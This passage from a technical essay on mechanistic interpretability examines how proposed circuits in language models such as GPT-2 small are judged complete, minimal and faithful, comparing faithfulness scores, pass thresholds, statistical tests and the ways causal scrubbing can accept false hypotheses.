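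A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only ten random subsets, each class of heads, and ten subsets that a greedy search built one node at a time to maximize the score. The random subsets and the classes had small scores. The greedy search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, nearly the size of the whole effect, so the circuit is incomplete by the paper's definition. These subsets mixed heads from several classes and usually had no obvious meaning.

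For comparison, they tested a circuit of 13 heads that left out the backup and negative heads and some of the earlier ones. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so half the heads reproduced the model's average *better* than all 26 did. But removing random subsets or whole classes quickly exposed this smaller circuit as incomplete. Someone who chose between the two circuits by faithfulness alone would have picked the less complete one. (The greedy search found similarly large scores for both.)

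The minimality test asks whether each head $v$ in the circuit has some set $K$ of other circuit heads for which the minimality score is high:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

The set $K$ is needed because heads can compensate for one another. Removing a Name Mover Head may have little effect while the other Name Movers are active, so for most heads Wang and colleagues took $K$ to be the rest of the head's class. With these choices of $K$, removing any head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. This shows that every head has some effect, but 1% is only about 0.04 logits, so it doesn't show that every head is important.

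### Two components and three gates

The difference between these claims is easiest to see with two components. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built a tiny transformer in which two heads, $A_1$ and $A_2$, feed one output node. Each head outputs 1 normally and 0 when ablated. If $x$ is the sum of their outputs and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, the output node can work as any of three gates:

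- AND: $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$, which is 1 only if both heads are active
- OR: $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$, which is 1 if either head is active
- Additive: $x$ itself, with $A_2$ changed to output 1.5, so the normal total is 2.5

Unless the proposed circuit includes the output node, that node keeps running in both tests.

| Gate | Proposed circuit | Output of circuit alone | Output without circuit | Sufficient | Necessary | Complete |
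|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | $A_1$ | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | No | Yes | No |
| OR | $A_1$ | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Additive | $A_1$ | 1 of 2.5 | 1.5 of 2.5 | Partly | Partly | No |
| OR | $A_1$ and the output node | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any | $A_1$ and $A_2$ | All | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The circuit made of $A_1$ and the output node is the most misleading. It works alone and the model fails without it, yet it omits $A_2$. The omission shows up in the completeness formula when $K$ is $A_1$, because without $A_1$ the circuit outputs 0 while the model still outputs 1.

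The OR gate also shows why the minimality formula needs $K$. Removing either head alone from the full circuit doesn't change the output, so a researcher who tested the heads only one at a time would reject both. But once $A_2$ is gone, removing $A_1$ changes the output from 1 to 0.

### Recovering whole gates

Most circuit-finding algorithms start from a normal run and corrupt one connection at a time, which Chen and colleagues call noising. If two connections feed an AND gate, corrupting either one breaks the output, so noising finds both, but if they feed an OR gate, corrupting only one leaves the output unchanged. ACDC therefore discards the first OR-gate connection it tests and keeps the second, so the circuit it finds depends on the order of the search. Edge attribution patching scores each connection while the other is intact, so it misses both.

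Denoising starts from a corrupted run and restores one connection at a time. It finds both connections of an OR gate but can miss connections of an AND gate, just as noising can for an OR gate. Both procedures find additive connections. Chen and colleagues therefore run both and compare the results. They assign connections found only by noising to AND gates and those found only by denoising to OR gates, and they classify connections found by both as additive. This works only if the two procedures produce circuits of about the same size, since otherwise additive connections end up in the wrong group.

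They applied this to GPT-2 small on the name task and two others, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing the combined circuit hurt performance more than removing a circuit of the same size found by noising alone. With ACDC and with edge pruning, a method that learns which connections to keep, the combined circuits were about as faithful as those found by noising alone.

The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. Chen and colleagues found 30 circuits with each method and counted the connections that differed between pairs of them. For name-task circuits of 1,000 connections, pairs found by noising differed on more connections than combined pairs did, on average 21.8 more with ACDC, 4.7 more with edge attribution patching and 89.6 more with edge pruning.

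This is evidence that half-found OR gates cause some of the instability in circuit discovery, but it doesn't establish completeness. Edge attribution patching misses OR gates entirely under noising, yet it gave the most stable circuits of the three methods. Chen and colleagues also measure completeness by removing the circuit and checking how far performance falls, which is a test of necessity by the definitions above. Removing a large circuit also removes downstream connections, so the task can fail even if the circuit is missing half of an OR gate, as in the toy example with the output node.

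The sorted connections fit the prose account of the name task. AND gates mostly joined heads with different roles, such as the Duplicate Token and Previous Token Heads that feed an Induction Head. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same role, such as several Induction Heads that feed one S-Inhibition Head.

### Self-repair

A plain OR gate has two active branches, but in a trained model a component can also change its behaviour when another fails, which researchers call self-repair. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Mover Heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Backup heads took over, though only four of the eight closely resemble the originals. The Negative Name Mover Heads also pushed less against the right name, and one began to push towards it. Wang and colleagues suspect that dropout during training caused the effect but did not test this.

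When Gong and colleagues removed the Name Movers, the logit difference on their prompts fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together had 1.9 times the effect of removing each separately and adding the results, so ablating either group alone understates its role.

A fully dormant backup is even harder to find. In the Backup network described earlier, the output uses a second component only if the first holds 0. In the intact network, ablating the second component has no effect, as with a component that isn't connected to the output. But if the first component has already been set to 0, ablating the second raises the squared error from 0 to 1. Gong and colleagues proved that scores based on each component's activation, gradient and individual ablation effect in the intact model can't always distinguish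 a dormant backup from a disconnected component.

Their method, conditional co-ablation, compares a component's effect before and after the removal of a chosen set $S$:

$$\text{score}(u) = E(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - E(u \mid S \text{ intact})$$

Here $E$ is the size of the change in the model's next-token distribution when $u$ is ablated. This is the ranking of backup heads mentioned in the discussion of baselines. With the Name Movers as $S$, it scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best ranking based on the intact model. With other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, it scored 0.40, no better than chance, so the method was not just finding heads that matter in any damaged model.

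They also held the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs while removing the Name Movers, so that these heads could not compensate. This caused a further loss of 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 for random heads, though the result for random heads varied widely.

To see whether the method could complete a circuit, they compared how much the circuit and the full model each lost when the Name Movers were removed. The two losses differed by 0.47 for a circuit without backups, 0.30 for the documented circuit and 0.24 after adding the eight top-ranked heads. Adding random heads left the difference at 0.50. The top-ranked heads therefore improved the circuit, but this test covers only one choice of $K$, so it doesn't show that the new circuit would pass a greedy search like the one the original failed.

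The evidence from outside the name task is weaker. In eight other models, the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation completed an induction circuit better than random heads did, but they beat the next-best induction heads in only five of the eight.

Whether a circuit should include dormant backup heads depends on the claim. An account of how GPT-2 small normally picks the name can omit the backups almost entirely, but a prediction of what happens after someone disables the Name Movers must include them.

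### Circuits that other tasks need too

A circuit can be necessary for a task only because the model needs it for everything. Li and Subramani tested for this on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the name task, a multiple-choice task about colours, and two sets of science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored the model's components and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept in at least half of its examples. They then removed each circuit in turn and measured accuracy on all six tasks.

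With attention heads and whole MLP layers as components, the circuits were consistent, and the task circuit typically covered 88.6% of the circuit for a single example. But they were barely specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with a different way of scoring components. Li and Subramani report the average damage, not how often it occurs.

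Circuits made of individual MLP neurons showed the opposite pattern. Removing a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 29.4 points more than removing another task's, but the task circuit typically covered only 3.9% of an example's circuit. These circuits were more specific to their tasks, yet in Gemma-2-2B, addition and the three multiple-choice tasks still lost 26 to 31% of their normal accuracy when another task's neurons were removed.

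Much of the overlap between the coarser circuits comes from MLP layers. In the two Gemma models, whole MLP layers made up over 90% of these circuits, and the circuits for Boolean logic and the name task were identical. The same set of layers is unlikely to explain both tasks. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running and ablated only heads, so the 26 IOI heads may be more specific than these circuits. Still, the results show that a drop in accuracy after ablation is weak evidence that a circuit is specific to a task unless the researcher also measures the damage to other tasks.

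### A circuit that beats its model

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) applied Wang and colleagues' criteria to a much larger circuit. They gave Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 1,152 attention heads, a list of sentences with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", then asked it to label a new one. In their account, "writer" heads store each sentence's class at its label token. When the model reaches the new sentence, "reader" heads find labels with a matching class and "copier" heads help turn them into an answer, while "brake" heads make the most recent label less likely.

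To test sufficiency, they kept only the circuit's heads and the late MLPs at the final token, where the model gives its answer. They replaced every other head's output at that token with its output on another prompt that used the same pair of labels. Earlier tokens ran normally, so the test covers how the model reads the stored labels, not how it stores them. The intact model's margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, was 0.55 for symbol labels and 1.14 for rare-word labels.

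| Heads kept | Change in margin, symbol labels | Change in margin, rare-word labels |
|---|---|---|
| 79 circuit heads | −0.28 | −0.47 |
| Random set of about 79 | −0.65 | −0.98 |
| 189 circuit heads | +0.89 | +1.26 |

Gao and Gao say that the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin, but the figures in the table give 49% and 59%. The other 110 heads came from a search on prompts whose labels were meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food". These heads had seemed to matter little on symbol labels, but adding all of them raised the circuit from below the intact model to well above it.

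Gao and Gao call the circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, because removing the remaining late heads no longer lowers the margin. However, Wang and colleagues' formula penalizes a score that is too high as much as one that is too low. The margin of the 189-head circuit differs from the model's by 0.89 and 1.26, more than that of the 79-head circuit does, probably because most of the heads still missing lower the margin. The larger circuit performs the task better but matches the model less closely. The IOI circuit would have the same problem if it left out the Negative Name Mover Heads.

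Minimality fails in an unfamiliar way, because the readers matter together but no single one is necessary. Removing any one reader lowered the margin by at most 0.09, but removing 20 together lowered it by 0.74, while removing 20 random heads had almost no effect. Gao and Gao's explanation is that no head directly contributes more than 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. The readers resemble an additive gate with dozens of small inputs.

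The heads also aren't simply spare copies of one another. Gao and Gao removed 17 of the 20 readers, which reduced performance on rare-word labels by 0.89. When they quadrupled the output of the other three, performance was still 0.46 short. They haven't run Wang and colleagues' version of the minimality test, which removes other heads first, so some of the 189 heads may turn out to be unnecessary. In a population like this, any list of heads depends on the smallest contribution the researcher chooses to count.

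### What the verbs imply

Prose accounts seldom name any of the four claims, but their verbs imply them. Wang and colleagues use all three verbs below. I give the usual reading of each verb, but writers don't always intend it.

| Verb | What it usually implies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit "implements" the task | Sufficiency, and that the parts carry out the stated algorithm | Whether another circuit does the same job |
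| The circuit "is responsible for" the behaviour | Sufficiency and necessity, and often completeness | Whether other behaviours need the same components |
| The model "relies on" the circuit | Necessity | Whether the circuit would be enough alone |

"Relies on" is most ambiguous when other parts of a model compensate for an ablated component. GPT-2 small uses its Name Mover Heads on ordinary prompts, so in one sense it relies on them, but ablating them reduces its performance only slightly. A description can state both facts: "The Name Mover Heads normally copy the name, and other heads largely compensate when the Name Mover Heads are ablated."

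## Faithfulness scores and the threshold for accepting a hypothesis

Tests of sufficiency, necessity and completeness all compare outputs, so they need a score that expresses the comparison as a number and usually a threshold for accepting it. Several scores are in use. Below, $C$, $M$ and $\varnothing$ again stand for the circuit, the full model and the fully ablated model.

| Score | Formula | Best value |
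|---|---|---|
| Normalised logit difference | $\dfrac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$ | 1 |
| Task accuracy | $\Pr[\hat y_C(x)=y(x)]$ | The model's own accuracy |
| Answer agreement | $\Pr[\hat y_C(x)=\hat y_M(x)]$ | 1 |
| KL divergence | $\mathbb{E}_x\sum_k p_M(k\mid x)\,\ln\dfrac{p_M(k\mid x)}{p_C(k\mid x)}$ | 0 |

Here $m$ is the average logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, $y$ is the right answer, $\hat y$ is the answer with the highest score, and $p(k\mid x)$ is the probability of token $k$ on prompt $x$. Accuracy and agreement depend only on which answer scores highest, not on its margin over the others. KL divergence compares the probabilities of all tokens on each prompt, then averages over prompts.

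### Two circuits that swap places

Suppose a model chooses between two names on four prompts and gets the last one wrong. Ablating everything leaves a logit difference of 0. Two proposed circuits give these made-up logit differences:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Average | 1.5 | 2 | 0.75 |

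| Score | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised logit difference | 133% | 50% |
| Task accuracy (model: 75%) | 75% | 75% |
| Answer agreement | 50% | 100% |
| KL divergence | 0.26 | 0.05 |

A passes and B fails if the threshold is 80% of the logit difference, but the results reverse if it is 80% agreement. Accuracy doesn't distinguish them, even though A gets different prompts right than the model does. A's KL divergence is almost as high as the 0.29 produced by ablating everything, which leaves the two names equally likely.

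A's 133% is possible because the ratio has no upper limit. A circuit scores above 100% whenever it favors the right answer more strongly than the full model does. This can happen when the circuit leaves out components that work against that answer, such as the Negative Name Mover Heads. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a score of 3.48. Adding more features moved the score slowly and unevenly towards 1.

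A mismatch like circuit A's occurs in GPT-2 small. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured answer agreement separately on the prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong. Under mean ablation, the IOI circuit had a normalised logit difference of 0.956 and chose the same name as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. GPT-2 small errs on fewer than 1% of these prompts, so agreement over all prompts would still be about 99%.

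KL divergence and agreement can also rank circuits differently. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits found by four search methods. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the lower KL divergence gave worse answers on new prompts. These answers were also measured with the rest of the model ablated, so the result shows a disagreement between two scores rather than between a score and the true mechanism, although the paper describes it as a failure to recognise the better circuit. Some of the reversals may be sampling error, because each set had only 100 prompts.

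The evidence from small models with known mechanisms is more reassuring. With activations from other prompts as replacements, KL divergence favoured a worse circuit over the known mechanism in at most 9.3% of comparisons on any task. The average loss of agreement in those cases was less than 0.4 percentage points.

### Scoring a method over many circuit sizes

A search method can usually produce circuits of any size, and its score depends on where the researcher stops. In the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues avoid this choice by scoring a whole series of circuits. They also split faithfulness in two, because researchers had used the word both for finding components that help with a task and for finding all components with a strong effect, helpful or not:

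$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit a method finds when allowed to keep a share $k$ of the model's connections, and $f$ is the normalised logit difference. A higher integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better, while the best value for the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0. Mueller and colleagues measure $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and estimate both areas from those points.

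In a simpler series, $f$ is 0 with no connections, 1.4 with half of them and 1 with all of them. The same rule gives a CPR of 0.95 and a CMD of 0.45. In the CPR, the overshoot with half the connections offsets most of the shortfall with none, while the CMD counts both as errors.

A high CPR therefore doesn't mean that the circuits resemble the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists CPR values of up to 3.20. For GPT-2 small on the name task, one method scored 2.43 on CPR and 0.03 on CMD. It must have used a different series of circuits for each score, because the CMD of a single series is always at least as large as its CPR's distance from 1.

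*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding components that work against the right answer, since including them lowers $f$. The objection is fair for small circuits, which may include such a component before the ones it counteracts, but weaker for circuits large enough to include both.

As a reference point, random circuits have a CMD of 0.75 on GPT-2 small and the name task, compared with 0.02 or 0.03 for the best methods. But a method can score 0.75 even if its circuits recover nothing until they contain more than half the connections, so beating the random baseline is easy. Circuits with less than 5% of the connections, the ones people might hope to understand, also cover only 5% of the range over which CMD is integrated.

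### Averages and single inputs

A normalised logit difference compares two averages. The alternative is to compare the outputs on each prompt and then average the differences. With $d$ for the logit difference on one prompt, the two kinds of error are

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[d_C]-\mathbb{E}[d_M]\,\big| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\big|d_C-d_M\big|$$

Circuit A is closer to the model on average, with an error of 0.5 compared with 0.75 for circuit B. But B is closer on a typical prompt, where its error is 1 and A's is 2.

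The argument for averages is that someone who asks why a model does well on a test set, perhaps to predict whether it will do well on new data, is asking about average performance. The model's individual outputs also contain nearly random interference between unrelated computations. If this interference raised or lowered every logit difference by 2, an account that captured everything else perfectly would have a per-prompt error of 2, the same as circuit A, even though it omitted nothing that would help with the prediction. Chan and colleagues chose averages for causal scrubbing partly for this reason.

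The argument for scoring each input separately is that errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, so a false account can match the average. Miller and colleagues add that a good circuit's scores should vary little between prompts. If they vary a lot, the average may come from very high and very low scores balancing out. Miller and colleagues also recommend reporting the worst cases. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) reported them for a million pairs of original and corrupted prompts. For the name and docstring circuits, the worst KL divergence was more than five standard deviations above the mean. A million draws from a normal distribution would typically include one nearly that far out, so the large size of these circuits' standard deviations matters more.

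A per-input ratio becomes unstable when the model's logit difference on that prompt is close to zero, which probably explains the scores of tens of thousands of percent that Miller and colleagues found. In the example, averaging the four per-prompt ratios gives circuit A 6% instead of 133%. Using a difference or a KL divergence avoids this problem. Testing on one prompt is also not enough. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a small, wrong circuit can match the model on a single input by coincidence. Adding the right connections can then make the match on that input worse while bringing the circuit closer to the model overall.

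Experiments can partly settle whether a mismatch is noise. Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads omitted from the IOI circuit that would make it reproduce the model's wrong answers. On a fresh set of prompts, adding 63 combinations of head and token position raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 points. Random additions of a similar kind did worse. Most of these errors therefore had specific causes outside the circuit, which a score based on averages had barely reflected.

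The choice of faithfulness score depends on the claim being tested. An average score is suitable for testing whether certain heads account for GPT-2 small's success on the name task. Testing whether these heads compute what the model computes requires a score for each input, ideally reported separately for right and wrong answers.

### Where a pass mark could come from

Many pass marks are conventions. *GKnow* (2026), a study of how language models handle gender, looks for the smallest circuits that recover at least 80% of the model's performance, and Zhang and colleagues use 85% for some of theirs. Such choices can decide a conclusion. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares the name-task circuits of two models, one with standard training and one with adversarial training:

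| Faithfulness required | Smaller circuit |
|---|---|
| 70% | Standard model |
| 80–85% | Tie |
| 90% | Adversarially trained model (1,000 connections against 4,000) |
| 95% | Adversarially trained model (2,000 against 16,000) |

The paper excludes circuits with faithfulness below 85%. This removes the reversal but still leaves a choice between a tie and an eightfold difference.

A faithfulness percentage also depends on which logit difference counts as 0%. If the replacement activations come from prompts with the opposite answer, ablating every component might move the average logit difference from 3 to −3. A circuit with a logit difference of 0, which favors neither name, would then score 50%, and a circuit that just reached 80% would have a logit difference of 1.8, or 60% of the full model's.

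Researchers can at least fix the number before they see the result. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, did this for a two-layer transformer that tracks nested brackets. The study set four bars for a written specification of the model's algorithm:

| What the bar compares | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | KL divergence below 0.0001 | 0.000174 |
| Weights | Largest mean squared difference below 0.001 | 0 |
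| Effects of patching components | Correlation between prediction and measurement above 0.99 | 0.9996 |
| Losses after ablating components | Correlation between prediction and measurement above 0.99 | 0.9997 |

McCann set the first threshold at roughly the level of noise in the model's own outputs, and the second at about 1% of the typical size of a weight. The 0.99 threshold looks more like a convention. The outputs missed their threshold by a factor of 1.74, and McCann reported a near-miss instead of relaxing it.

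McCann acknowledges that the other three results are much less impressive than they look. The specification was the trained model itself with labels added, so the weights had to match. The method for predicting the effects is mathematically equivalent to measuring them, apart from rounding. Fixing a bar in advance stops researchers from moving it later, but it doesn't make a test informative if the specification is bound to pass. When McCann applied the specification to four other training runs of the same model, the outputs met the bar in three of them, but the correlations fell to between 0.52 and 0.69 and the weights failed every time.

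McCann also built a decoy by damaging the part of the model that gives the brackets' nesting depth. The decoy's KL divergence was 0.226, almost a thousand times that of the real model on the same sample. This comparison is more informative than whether the real model met the first threshold, because it shows how small the near miss was compared with the effect of a real defect.

### Null hypotheses and random circuits

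Statistics offers another source of pass marks. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals for a circuit into null hypotheses, meaning claims that stand unless the data give strong evidence against them:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a prompt.
- Independence: after the circuit is knocked out, the remaining model's score on a prompt is unrelated to the full model's score.
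- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit changes its output more than removing an irrelevant one would, at least 90% of the time.

For equivalence, with $\Delta$ as the circuit's score minus the model's, the null hypothesis is

$$\left|\Pr(\Delta>0)-\tfrac12\right|<0.1$$

so the circuit should win on between 40% and 60% of prompts. For minimality, Shi and colleagues had no list of irrelevant connections, so they added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing connections from those.

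Two of the six published circuits tested came from tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs, and match those models exactly by design. The "greater-than" circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

| Circuit | Equivalence (share of prompts the circuit wins) | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
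| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail | Unclear |
| Name task (IOI) | Fail (24%) | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail | Fail |

The paper contradicts itself on the docstring circuit, which passes minimality in the main results but fails in the appendix. The failures on minimality were sizable. Removing about 20% of the connections from the IOI circuit, or about half of those from the greater-than circuit, barely changed how closely each circuit matched the model.

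The equivalence test is oddly strict because it counts how often a circuit scores higher than the model but ignores the size of the difference. Circuit A in the example scores higher on two of four prompts, and at that rate over many prompts it would pass. Circuit B scores higher on only one of four and at that rate would fail, although it always gives the model's answer. A circuit whose logit difference was always 0.01 below the model's would also fail. A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when the data are insufficient to reject the null hypothesis, so a small dataset makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues note that they did not measure how often these tests miss a bad circuit.

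They also ran two looser tests against random circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits matched the model better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the induction and docstring circuits did better than random ones containing 30%. This is good evidence that the circuits' components were not picked arbitrarily, but weaker evidence that they are the right ones, since a random circuit can fail by missing a single essential connection.

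Knocking circuits out gave less clear results. Knocking out each of the four did more damage than knocking out random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. But when the replacement activations came from corrupted prompts, knocking out the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model. Shi and colleagues concluded that damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

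### Bounds that allow repeated checking

Any of these scores comes from a finite sample, and researchers often look at the results as they arrive and stop when they seem clear. An ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the researcher fixes the sample size beforehand. Asiaee replaces it with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value $\theta$ at once with probability at least $1-\delta$:

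$$\Pr(\theta\in[\hat\theta_n-b_n,\ \hat\theta_n+b_n]\ \text{for every } n)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

In the simplest version, for scores between 0 and 1,

$$b_n=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}},\qquad \delta_n=\frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

The method divides the permitted chance of error, $\delta$, among all possible stopping points, so the shares $\delta_n$ add up to $\delta$. After 2,000 samples at 95% confidence, the interval is ±0.070, compared with ±0.030 for the corresponding fixed-sample interval. A second version, which adapts to how much the scores vary, narrowed the interval to about ±0.005 in Asiaee's experiments on GPT-2 small.

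Those experiments restored sets of 3 to 13 heads on corrupted name-task prompts and measured how much of the original logit difference came back. Each set recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of it. The 13-head set passed a threshold of 0.95 after 357 samples and the 3-head set after 840, so the threshold did not distinguish a full set of heads from three Name Movers. Asiaee also limited each prompt's score to between 0 and 1, so a set that overshot the original logit difference would get a perfect score.

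Fidelity also depends on how often neurons are swapped and how agreement is measured, even when the bounds are narrow. In a small image classifier, Asiaee compared the network with a version that kept half the neurons in one layer. When each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two agreed 99.0% of the time, and the result easily passed a threshold of 0.90. At a 50% chance, they agreed 68.9% of the time. In another comparison at the 50% rate, fidelity was 0.674 when Asiaee counted matching answers and 0.578 with a version of KL divergence, and the intervals did not overlap. Asiaee states that the method reliably estimates a chosen quantity but can't establish that the quantity is the right one to estimate.

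### What a score supports

A faithfulness score alone supports a claim only about the test that produced it. In the IOI circuit's test, the 26 heads produce 87% of the model's average logit difference when the other heads' outputs are replaced with their means over three-name prompts. Bounds on the score extend the claim to new prompts from the same templates. The claim covers only the list of heads and positions, not the roles that Wang and colleagues gave them.

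Supporting the claim that these heads are special requires comparing their circuit with others. A comparison with random circuits of the same size can rule out the possibility that an arbitrary choice would score as well. Showing that a circuit is specific to one task also requires comparing it with circuits for related tasks. In *GKnow*, a circuit found for predicting gender from stereotypes scored higher on predicting gender from pronouns than the circuit found for the pronoun task.

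A claim about what the heads do should be compared with a rival account that permits different swaps. The first hypothesis about the parenthesis checker, for example, scored high but barely beat a constant guess, and a corrected version beat both the first hypothesis and the guess. The most defensible threshold for accepting an account is therefore its best rival's score with the same prompts and baseline, plus a margin for sampling error.

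## How false hypotheses pass causal tests

A hypothesis can specify its components, baseline and score, outperform every alternative anyone has thought of, and still be false. Causal tests compare outputs, and a wrong account can produce the right outputs, or at least the right average.

### Errors that cancel

In the two-digit toy model, the right answer is "true" if at least one digit is above 3. Suppose the model has learned a slightly wrong threshold, so that activation A records whether $z_1$ is above 4. The model then answers incorrectly when the first digit is exactly 4 and the second is 3 or less, which happens on 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% of inputs. A researcher who hasn't noticed the error claims that A records whether $z_1$ is above 3.

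Under this false hypothesis, A can take its value from any input whose first digit is between 4 and 9. One in six of those inputs begins with a 4, which makes A false when it should be true. This matters only if the reference input has a first digit above 3 and a second digit of 3 or less. If the test swaps A and B, the scrubbed model's error is

$$0.6 \times 0.4 \times \tfrac16 = 0.04$$

That is exactly the original model's error, so the loss recovered is 100%. But the two models are wrong on different inputs. On the 24% of inputs where the first digit decides the answer, each is wrong one time in six, independently of the other, so they disagree on

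$$0.24 \times 2 \times \tfrac16 \times \tfrac56 \approx 6.7\%$$

of all inputs. (Redrawing D's input too, as the full algorithm does, leaves the error at 4% and raises the disagreement to 7.6%.)

Earlier, the opposite mistake, claiming a threshold of 4 for a model that used 3, scored only 76%. That model was always right, so swaps could only introduce errors. Here, swaps correct the model's answer on inputs that begin with 4 exactly as often as they make it wrong on other inputs.

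A more extreme case is the hypothesis that the model's output is the right answer. Scrubbing replaces each output with the model's output on another input with the same right answer. This moves the mistakes around without changing how many there are, so the hypothesis gets 100% no matter how often the model is wrong.

Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) looked for such failures in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, using small hand-built computations whose mechanisms they knew. Scrubbing did well at first. They built a graph that adds four digits in a fixed order, ((a + b) + c) + d, and tested 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order. Swapping a and b made no difference, as it shouldn't, and the loss rose as more of the intermediate sums were wrong. This graph always gave the right total, though. When they turned to models that make mistakes, scrubbing accepted two false hypotheses:

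| What the model returns | Right answer | False hypothesis | Model's error | Scrubbed error | Error with shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first of two bits | 1 if the bits differ, otherwise 0 | It returns the second bit | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| The sum of a list, plus 2 | The sum | The last item (always +1 or −1) is irrelevant | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

The two-bit example is less damaging than it looks because the model does no better than shuffled answers. The formula for loss recovered therefore divides by zero, although Scheurer and colleagues report a value of 100%.

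In the list example, which is stronger, the replacement for the last item has the same value half the time, so the error stays at 2. A quarter of the time, −1 replaces +1, which cancels the model's offset and reduces the error to 0. In the remaining quarter, +1 replaces −1 and the error rises to 4. The average error is still 2, but the average squared error rises from 4 to 6, so measuring squared error would have revealed the mistake.

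Scheurer and colleagues advise caution with models that do badly on a task and recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs. A model that predicts ordinary text never has zero loss, so some cancellation is nearly always possible.

Published circuits can also match the model on average but give different answers on individual prompts. Zhang and colleagues used mean ablation to test a circuit, found by hand, for completing Python documentation. Its normalised score was 1.017, almost a perfect match on average, but it gave the model's answer on only 77.1% of the prompts the model got right and 35.8% of those the model got wrong.

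### The same answers by different steps

Two functions are extensionally equivalent if they give the same output on every input, even if they compute it differently. A node in an interpretation graph specifies only the input-output function that some part of the network computes, so the node "sorts the list" is correct whichever sorting method that part uses.

To sort the list [3, 1, 4, 2], mergesort sorts each half and merges the results, so one of its intermediate values is the sorted first half, [1, 3]. Quicksort picks a pivot, say the first number, and separately sorts the smaller numbers, [1, 2], and the larger ones, [4]. A hypothesis has to name an intermediate step to distinguish the two. If it says that a certain activation holds the sorted first half, a test can replace that activation with its value on [3, 1, 6, 5]. This list starts with the same two numbers, so the hypothesis predicts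 that the output will stay the same. If the network actually uses quicksort and the activation holds the smaller numbers, its value on the second list is [1]. The network then outputs [1, 3, 4], which is missing the 2, and the hypothesis fails.

Naming more steps makes the claim more specific, but each new node can still stand for several computations. In an example from Scheurer and colleagues, the graph checks whether $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$, while the hypothesis is that it checks whether $x_0 > x_1$. The two checks always agree on digits from 1 to 9, and the scrubbed loss is 0. With $x_0 = 2$ and $x_1 = -1$, however, the graph outputs "no" and the hypothesis predicts "yes". A test on positive numbers couldn't have revealed this difference, and anyone who used the hypothesis to predict behaviour on new inputs would be misled. Causal abstraction also leaves open which computation each node performs,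 and it has to exclude trivial alignment maps as well.

### Redwood's own counterexamples

Chan and colleagues described three ways a false hypothesis can pass their own test. In each, testing the hypothesis breaks a correlation that was hurting the model's performance, and the resulting improvement can hide an omission elsewhere in the hypothesis.

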